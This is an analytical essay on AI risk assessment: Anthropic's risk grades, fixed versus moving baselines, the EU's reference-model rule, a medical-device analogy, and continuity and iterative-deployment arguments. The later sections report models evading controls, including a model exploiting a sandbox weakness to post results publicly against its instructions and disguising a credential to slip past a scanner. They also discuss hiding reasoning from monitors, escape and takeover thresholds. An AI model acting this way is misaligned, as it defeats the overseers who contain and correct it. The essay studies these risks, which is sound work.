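Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These skills make harmful attempts more likely to succeed and good results on behaviour tests less reassuring.

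Ability in biology hardly seems to have changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Specialists who had tested both models for help with weapons rated the newer one equal to or lower than the older one. Anyone who argues that each new model is riskier than the last would have to identify some other source of added risk in Mythos 5.1.

### How far to trust the grades

Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models, so outside checks matter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report on all its models. The section covered the risk that AI, by automating research and development, could speed up weapons research, or AI research itself, faster than people can adapt. Anthropic had called this risk "very low", based partly on a survey about how its models were being used internally.

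METR thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument left out how much AI might speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

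METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the February evidence. It accepted "very low" because its own later tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. Some of the evidence missing in February thus came from the model being in use, which fits the reassurance argument. But METR published its review a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the outside review of Opus 4.6 was still under way when the company took the next, larger step.

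Some of Anthropic's own tests also no longer measure progress. In August, the company described an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once models score near the maximum on a test, the test can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly more capable.

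The remaining measures differ on how much Model 2 improved on Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of how far a model can stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, a large gain over Mythos 5's 50.3%. Mythos 5 had scored lower on that test than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%.

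Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, and according to The Next Web, the model has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. But staff use it heavily for coding and other work. The April report was mainly about what a model might do with access to its developer's own systems, so a model can pose this kind of risk without being released.

Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The August report also disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not work on the platforms where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the company's normal review could not have caught any misuse.

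Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations, most of them from the company's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did no harm, but Anthropic said that after finding it, the company thought other unknown gaps were more likely to exist.

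Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk that the company's models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The discovery also led Anthropic to revise that February rating to "low" in August. In September, it rated the risk "low". A reader who compared the September rating with the original February one would conclude that the danger had grown. With the correction, the two ratings are the same, and the danger may even have fallen once the company closed the gap.

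The definitions of risk thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them. It now covers AI that could replace scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its models may already give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to the same weapons. If a threshold changes between models, the fact that they all fall below it is weaker evidence that risk has not increased.

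Before publishing in August, Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to compare the draft report with its internal documents and messages. The review called the draft candid overall but one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted this as fair but published without fixing it, saying that more time would have helped. A model's review of a report about models like itself can't replace an outside audit. METR has since agreed to investigate the July incidents independently, and Anthropic is giving it access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

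### What a change of grade can mean

Anthropic doesn't attach probabilities to "low" and "very low". If "very low" meant a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, and "low" meant 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the August change could have been an increase from 0.9 to 1.1 in 1,000, which hardly matters, or from 1 in a million to 9 in 1,000. Risk could also have grown or fallen eightfold between August and November without leaving the "low" band.

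The grades concern a model's effect on the chance of a later catastrophe, and the April report gave an increase of 50% or more as an example of a very large effect. If, hypothetically, that chance was already 4% and a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising it to 6%, the model's expected contribution would be only 2 in 100,000. A model can therefore be rated "very low" even if the total risk from AI is fairly high, with most of it coming from systems that don't exist yet.

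The premise that each step is more dangerous than the last requires only a ranking of models by risk. The description of the risk as "higher than for previous models" therefore supports the premise for the step to Mythos Preview. The claim that many small steps add up to an intolerable risk also requires an estimate of the risk at each step. Someone could reasonably call a risk of 0.1% or 0.5% per step "very low", but over twenty steps the total risk is about 2% in the first case and 9.5% in the second.

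The ratings also mostly describe the risk from models already in use, and provide little information about the hazard of training the next one. So Anthropic considered one step riskier than those before it, but for several later steps the evidence is too coarse to show whether risk went up or down. This supports a weaker claim than the premise that each new model has been riskier than the last, though it gives no reason to think that risk has been falling.

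### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction, at least in cybersecurity. In 2025, Coulton reported that the company was planning as though its new models could reach the "High" level of risk. By August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI was delaying Astra because the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, the next level up. OpenAI has since made Astra public.

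OpenAI's levels are hard to compare with Anthropic's ratings because OpenAI's describe what a model could do, while Anthropic's describe the risk that remains after mitigations. Delaying a release also reduces that remaining risk for a time.

There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind. When Anthropic disclosed its eleven-month gap, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that finds and reports such failures will tend to seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look for them, so differences between companies' published records may partly reflect how much each discloses.

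### Software flaws found and exploited

Some evidence from cybersecurity doesn't depend on companies' ratings of themselves. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

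Attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as in 2025, although the average flaw is no more likely to be exploited than before. A 1.4% share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while the same share of fewer than 50,000 in 2025 would have been fewer than 700.

Whether this has made the world more dangerous depends on what happens to the flaws. Most of them were presumably in the software before anyone recorded them, and a maintainer who learns of a flaw can fix it before an attacker finds it independently. But finding flaws is currently much faster than fixing them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

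The count of exploited flaws also gives equal weight to minor and disastrous ones, and it will probably grow as attackers get to recently recorded flaws. It covers every AI model in use during the year, as well as attackers who used no AI, so nobody can attribute the increase to a particular release. Someone who thinks the overall trend is dangerous can cite these figures, but the figures can't show that each new model was riskier than the last.

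## Choosing what a new model is compared with

The escalation argument's second premise is that each step looks acceptable when people compare it with the one before. Whether a step looks acceptable depends on what it is compared with, and some dangerous industries leave little choice about that. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives these examples and contrasts them with frontier AI, where companies increasingly report the risk a model adds to a baseline, and choose different baselines.

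### Four kinds of baseline

Evaluators can compare a new model with people by giving both the same tasks. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers need to measure human performance much more carefully. The comparison also measures ability rather than risk. A model that is no better than a good virologist could still be very dangerous, because good virologists are scarce and a company can run thousands of copies of a model.

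A new model can also be compared with the world at an earlier date, which gives a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Assessors split an attack into steps and estimate how each step would go without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. They then repeat the estimates with language models included, and the difference is the marginal risk.

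Without advanced AI, there is no risk of losing control of it, so the marginal risk of loss of control is the same as the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and not for those it creates. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

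A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one. This is convenient because the developer knows both well and can run the same tests on each. As an example, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

The last baseline is the riskiest model already available, the one an attacker would use if the new model didn't exist. That model may belong to a competitor, so a developer's baseline can change without the developer doing anything.

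### The same models under two baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack was 1 in 1,000 with the tools of 2023. A company then builds five models under a rule that each may add at most 0.5 in 1,000 to the baseline.

| Model | Yearly risk (per 1,000) | Added since previous model | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
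| B | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| D | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| E | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

All five models pass if the company compares each with its predecessor, although the risk nearly triples. If the company compares them with the tools of 2023, only Model A passes. To release Model B under this fixed baseline, the company would first have to add enough mitigations to bring the yearly risk down to 1.5 in 1,000.

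In principle, the moving baseline loses no information, since the five increases add up to the same 1.9. But someone would have to measure each increase accurately and keep a running total. If the company's tests can only detect increases of 0.6 or more, it will find no difference between each model and the previous one, and the running total will stay at zero. Comparing each model directly with the 2023 baseline would reveal the problem by Model B.

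A fixed baseline doesn't limit the combined risk from several companies' models. If ten companies each release a model that adds 0.5 in 1,000 to the 2023 level of risk, and these risks add up, the total increase is about 5 in 1,000, even though each model passed its own assessment. Capping the total would require someone to assess all the companies' models together.

### What companies use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes companies as choosing between static historical standards and marginal assessments, which take account of what is already possible. Static standards are clear and consistent, but they could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The forum also doubts that developers could keep to them without common industry standards. Threats also change over time for reasons unrelated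 to AI.

Marginal assessments can adapt to all this, but the forum warns that their adaptability may also allow risk creep. An irresponsible developer could also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

In June 2025, the forum's members were using different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when judging risk before mitigations. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools or other frontier models. Anthropic could therefore have judged a model seriously dangerous even if Meta would have found that it added nothing new.

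The forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information for others to check that they comply. This would keep mitigations from getting weaker, but risk could still rise because the same mitigations may be inadequate for a more capable model.

Chen and Alaga also found company policies inconsistent. They call a baseline without modern AI systems "pre-AI" and one that includes the riskiest available models "post-AI", and they warn about a shift toward post-AI baselines. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it is unacceptably high. The last recommendation is by far the most demanding, because a developer that measures only marginal risk will not know when total risk has reached that level.

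The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 still uses 2023 as a reference point for one threshold, which covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a team would "otherwise" have to recruit such an expert, and a footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed reference like this, a future model might never cross the threshold, because the team could already have used the previous model instead of the expert.

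The policy's threshold for automated AI research also has a partly fixed baseline. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. If Anthropic instead compared each year with the one before, progress could speed up by half every year and never meet this condition.

Anthropic also commits to reporting the absolute risk that remains after mitigations, and to acknowledging when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a risk report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely on a moving baseline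 without anyone noticing, but they don't set a maximum for the total risk.

### The case for marginal risk

Much of the argument for marginal risk comes from a dispute over open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Users can then remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) wrote that the "critical question" is how much risk these models add compared with closed models or older technology. They considered the evidence on this quite limited, and warned that several proposed regulations would fall disproportionately on developers of open models.

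Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor specifies the threat, then works out how large the risk would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the assessor presents evidence of the added risk, analyses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

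Criminals might use an open model to write fraudulent emails, for example, but they could already write such emails without it, and a spam filter that blocks suspicious links works whether a person or a model wrote the message. The added risk could therefore be small even if the model writes excellent fraudulent emails. If the model also let one criminal hold thousands of convincing conversations at once, existing defences might not be enough, and the added risk could be larger.

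The comparison can change how alarming a result looks. Suppose that 60 out of 100 amateurs with access to a model can write a workable plan for obtaining a dangerous virus. That result is much less informative about the model if 58 out of 100 can do it with a search engine. The method's developers, in their summary for the research institute Stanford HAI, cite an MIT study as an example of what can go wrong when researchers leave out such a comparison.

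Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models was low in some cases, but that existing research was insufficient to determine it for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk compared with closed models as unclear, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against baselines. A company that cites low marginal risk may therefore be relying on a comparison that nobody has made properly.

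One practical reason to use marginal risk is that absolute risk is hard to estimate. *MARIA* (2025) makes this argument about AI systems that replace an existing process. True outcomes may take years to appear or never be known, so assessors can more easily find out whether the new system does better than the old one. This comparison helps in choosing between the two, but it doesn't establish that either is safe, especially since *MARIA* notes that people consider some long-standing systems safe only by convention.

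Marginal risk also matters because a ban achieves little if the same help is available anyway. Suppose an amateur has a 2% chance of making a toxin with a model that anyone can download, and a new model would raise that chance to 2.1%. Blocking the new model prevents only the increase of 0.1 percentage points, and it deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. A regulator who looked only at the 2.1% would greatly overestimate what a ban could do.

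This reasoning is hard to fault for a single release, but the 2% is available "anyway" only because developers released earlier models, perhaps after making the same argument. If twenty releases each added 0.1 points, a regulator who accepted the argument every time would have allowed all of them, although blocking them all would have prevented the whole 2%. The argument is also weaker before the first dangerous release, so a regulator who intends to refuse a model has good reason to do so early.

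Open weights make this worse, since a company can withdraw a closed model but nobody can recall every copy of an open one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls judging open releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope", and warns that using existing models as a baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. For example, if each model could be up to 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could raise the risk by a factor of about 2.6.

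The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, presents marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models, with two reservations. The first is that estimating how a model will change risk once people are using it is complicated, because so much depends on the context. The second is that even if the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable, the increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk. This second reservation essentially combines premise 2 of the escalation argument with the possibility described in premise 4.

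### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Some rules let a product skip part of the usual checks if it closely resembles one that has already passed. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes such a rule. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to assess "systemic" risks, including weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. They then decide whether these risks are acceptable.

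For each of these risks, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
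- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other good reason to expect one.

A developer that meets the conditions doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate the model for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates the code requires for a developer's most capable models. It must still justify the comparison to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

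A new frontier model will rarely qualify, because companies build frontier models to score higher than earlier ones. The provision is more useful for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Its exception for minor increases could still let capabilities creep up. Suppose Model B is slightly more capable than Model A, C than B, and D than C. If C's developer can use B as the reference, and D's developer can use C, later models in the series could become far more capable than A without an outside evaluation.

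The code limits this by restricting which models can serve as references. A reference must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference, which usually means having built it. Because Model B skipped parts of the assessment, it doesn't seem to qualify, and C's developer would have to compare C with A. The small increases would then all be measured from A. However, the conditions don't explicitly mention this case, so a developer might argue that B qualifies because it went through every part of the assessment that applied to it.

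If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The weakest point is probably the exception for models that were on the market before the EU published the chapter. They can be references without having gone through the full assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

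The code also exempts developers from its commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for each model taken alone, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the baseline rises as open-weight models improve, so the exemption will cover models that would once have needed strong protection.

### Medical devices and a failed hip implant

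The United States has used a similar rule for medical devices for decades. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Manufacturers usually don't have to run a clinical trial.

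The predicate, the existing medical device that a new one is compared with, may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device. These chains can go back to products already on sale when Congress created the system in 1976, many of which had never had to be proved safe. The EU similarly accepts older AI models as references.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The implant was the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. It had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup, and the metal surfaces could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy did not have to test the implant in a clinical trial before selling it. The company recalled it in 2010, after data from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed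 another operation within five years.

This could happen even if every comparison was reasonable. Each manufacturer had to show that its device resembled an earlier one, but nobody had to compare the newest implant with the oldest or check how often the earlier devices failed in patients. Manufacturers can also cite several predicates for one product, so a new device may combine features that no patient has had together. AI developers face a similar problem when they give a familiar model new tools or let it work for longer without supervision. Each part may have a good record even though nobody has tested the combination.

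The American system is also less strict than the EU's code about references that turn out badly. A manufacturer can generally still cite a device that its maker has withdrawn from the market, unless the FDA ordered the removal or a court found that the device broke the law. Devices that reached the market by citing a device that later failed don't automatically need a new review.

### At least as safe as the old system

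European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Each new system can become the baseline for the next, but the baseline's risk cannot increase. If the second system is no riskier than the first, and the third no riskier than the second, then the third is no riskier than the first. The same holds for any number of systems.

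A rule that allows each system to be "only slightly worse" than the last does not limit how risky later systems can become, because the small increases add up. This risk creep happens only if the baseline moves and new systems may exceed it, so a regulator can prevent it by keeping the baseline fixed or by forbidding systems to exceed it.

If the rail principle were applied strictly to AI, Mythos Preview would have failed, since Anthropic itself rated it riskier than its predecessors. The company could have gone ahead only after adding mitigations that made up for the model's greater ability. People who think the earlier risk was negligible would find the principle much too strict, since it would forbid an increase from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion. The principle also doesn't help if existing systems are already too dangerous.

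Whether comparison with an earlier model keeps risk from creeping up also depends on who has to prove what. The 510(k) rule requires a device with new technology to be as safe as its predicate, which resembles the rail principle, yet it did not prevent the failure of the hip implant. Engineers can compare two rail systems using long accident records, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. A test that finds no difference between two AI models may be too crude to detect one. If a regulator accepts that result as proof that the new model is no riskier, the rule in practice allows models that are slightly worse. To prevent this, the developer would need to show that the new model is no riskier, with a margin large enough to cover the errors in the tests.

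## Whether a safe predecessor shows that its successor is safe

Tests alone can't show that a new model has no dangerous aims, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic's alignment researchers caution. Developers therefore also look at how earlier models behaved in real use. Much of the reassurance argument depends on the continuity argument, which is the inference that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models caused no serious harm.

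### The argument for Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Earlier frontier models, including Opus 4.6, were not good enough at concealment to hide consistent dangerous aims across heavy use.
2. If any of them had been pursuing such aims, someone would probably have noticed warning signs, and nobody did.
3. Anthropic's way of making models therefore tends to produce models without such aims, at least when the models are broadly similar.
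4. Anthropic made Mythos Preview in a similar way, so it probably has no such aims either.

Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the step from Opus 4.6 was unusually large. It still counted it as some evidence, at least for the parts of model development that matter most for alignment. *Claude Mythos the system card*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to continuity arguments in general and to this one especially.

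Anthropic also had some experimental support. Its researchers had tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company had limited confidence that the result would carry over.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety if people were likely to notice a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance that a company's training process gives models dangerous aims. If people would have noticed such aims 95% of the time, a clean record cuts the chance to about 0.6%. If they would have noticed only half the time, it cuts the chance to about 5%.

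Now suppose that people would have noticed 95% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that the new model is so different that the record doesn't apply to it. If the record doesn't apply, the chance of dangerous aims goes back to 10%. The overall chance is then about 3.4%, mostly because the new model might be that different. Anthropic's reservation about the size of the step could therefore matter more than everything it learned from Opus 4.6.

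### What the inference needs

Safe predecessors are evidence of a new model's safety only if the new model resembles them in whatever makes a model dangerous. Any failures in the older models also have to be visible, and people need enough time to see them.

Similar training may not make two models similar enough for the safety of one to show that the other is safe. In the April report, Anthropic writes that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the later training that shapes how a model behaves, and that its findings do not automatically extend to similar later models. This is hard to reconcile with relying on continuity between models, although Anthropic says it will probably redo the analysis for any training run that could change its conclusions.

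The company seems to have relied on a similar assumption again in August. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary of the August report, Anthropic assumed that its earlier models behave alike because it trains them in similar ways. This time the assumption had to hold across a smaller change between models. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that its internal Model 2 was not as big a jump as Mythos Preview had been.

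However, developers may not know how big the step from one model to the next is. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on its staff survey for Opus 4.6 because the model was too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work, and the survey covered only 16 people.

Failures can also be hard to see. A model might do nothing suspicious for many months to avoid being caught. Anthropic raised this possibility but thought it very unlikely in models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see clumsier failures first. But it also found that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at keeping things out of its written reasoning. So even if the clean record of Opus 4.6 is good evidence about Mythos Preview, a clean record for Mythos Preview would be weaker evidence about its successor.

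Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes its August case for low risk depends heavily on its models being bad at hiding things. He agrees that the models are probably bad at this for now, but much of the evidence comes from tests, which a model that was good at hiding things might recognise. He also worries about a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. If earlier models never had much to gain, their good behaviour is little evidence of how a model that does have much to gain will behave.

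Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out about two months apart, which is also too short a time to rule out a model that waits before misbehaving. In November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Two weeks might be enough to catch a model that keeps trying to break out of its sandbox, but probably not one that waits.

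### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is a policy based on the continuity argument. OpenAI wrote in its statement on safety and alignment that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected AI to advance in one sudden leap thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw an opportunity to learn.

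OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the policy in practice. OpenAI had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the task instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the credential.

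OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When the company replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

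OpenAI concluded that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", which seems fair, since use of the model exposed failures that tests had missed, and did so while few people had access. But the same episode counts against the continuity argument. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. Their good record partly reflected this lack of persistence, so it was a poor guide to what a more persistent model would do.

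OpenAI also could not fully undo the leak. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen it and used the model's method for training a small language model faster. Several record-setting entries cite the post, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous one either.

By November, the company was defending its policy after more serious incidents, in which its agents broke into several outside companies and government systems. Altman called these incidents part of the learning process. He argued that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times story. The affected companies had not agreed to be part of that process. On the same day, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described separate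 safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

In its most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI asks for more before each step. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, though OpenAI doesn't say where it should be. A safe predecessor would presumably be part of a developer's case for going ahead, but the developer would also need evidence about the new model's safeguards.

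### How gradual progress can become dangerous suddenly

Learning from each system works best if danger grows about as gradually as ability does, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. To take control from humans, for example, a model might have to copy itself out of a company's computers, design a virus, persuade people to help it and do AI research. Suppose it must succeed at all four and has the same independent chance of succeeding at each. An improvement of ten percentage points in that chance then adds much more danger when the model is already capable. To use invented numbers, going from 20% to 30% on each task raises the overall chance of success from 0.2% to 0.8%, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 41% to 66%.

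A missing ability can make the change even sharper. A model with a 90% chance of success at three of these tasks and no chance at the fourth can't succeed overall. If its successor has a 50% chance at the fourth, the overall chance jumps from zero to 36%. Developers can study the other abilities separately before the last one appears, but those abilities keep improving in the meantime. There may also be dangerous abilities that nobody is testing for.

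Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, make a more general case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book, by comparing AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. A little more uranium is enough to raise the average from just below one to just above it. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, an average of 0.99 leaves practically none after 1,000 generations, while 1.01 gives about 21 million.

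Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence has at least one such threshold. Human brains grew gradually and are very similar to chimpanzee brains except that they are three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. AI might cross a threshold when it can build smarter AI, which then builds even smarter AI. Nobody knows exactly what made the difference in humans, so nobody can tell how close a model is to such a threshold.

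The comparison with humans is a single, imperfect case. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that language and science, which greatly changed human life, may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They also say their main conclusion doesn't require a sudden jump, because they think AI that overtook people slowly would be just as deadly. They care about thresholds because these would give people less warning. If people wait until AI is a little better than every human at everything, they write, "it may well be too late".

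Iterative deployment relies on developers correcting mistakes, which they can do only while they can still stop or change the system. If a model past the threshold could prevent them from stopping or changing it, they could not apply what they learned from its failure.

Anthropic answers that partial failures would probably come first. A model trying to copy itself to an outside server might fail the first time, the company's monitoring would probably catch the failed attempt, and Anthropic could then add protections. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos Preview could do only limited damage if it escaped, so the benefit of catching an attempt arguably outweighs the harm from a successful one. Mowshowitz doubts that this would still be true of Model 2, whose escape he thinks could be quite bad.

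The invented figures for the four abilities partly support Anthropic's position. A model with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task would fail overall 15 times out of 16, and people would probably notice some of those failures long before the overall chance of success reached 66%. But this assumes that models are reckless enough to try before they are likely to succeed. A model that waited for a good opportunity might never have a partial failure for anyone to notice.

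Most of the evidence so far is of recklessness. OpenAI's long-running model openly told its users that it was getting around the scanner. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. This supports the expectation that current models will give warning signs, but it is weaker evidence about later models, which may be more patient and better at hiding what they do.

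### How large the steps are

If steps are getting larger, safe predecessors are becoming less informative. METR published two relevant estimates in November 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* is about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

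Whether this means steps are getting larger depends on how one measures them. A company that released a model every 3.6 months would double the time horizon each time, so each step would be the same size as a percentage but twice as large as the last in hours. An increase from 27 hours to 54 might let someone give a model a whole project that they previously had to split into parts.

Time horizons don't measure danger. A model that fails half the time may be too unreliable to carry out a long attack, and a model with a short time horizon could still do serious harm through a task that takes an expert an hour. Time horizons also don't measure what a model tends to do when left alone or how well its safeguards work. Yudkowsky and Soares point out about METR's earlier data that a smooth curve doesn't mean the results will be mild.

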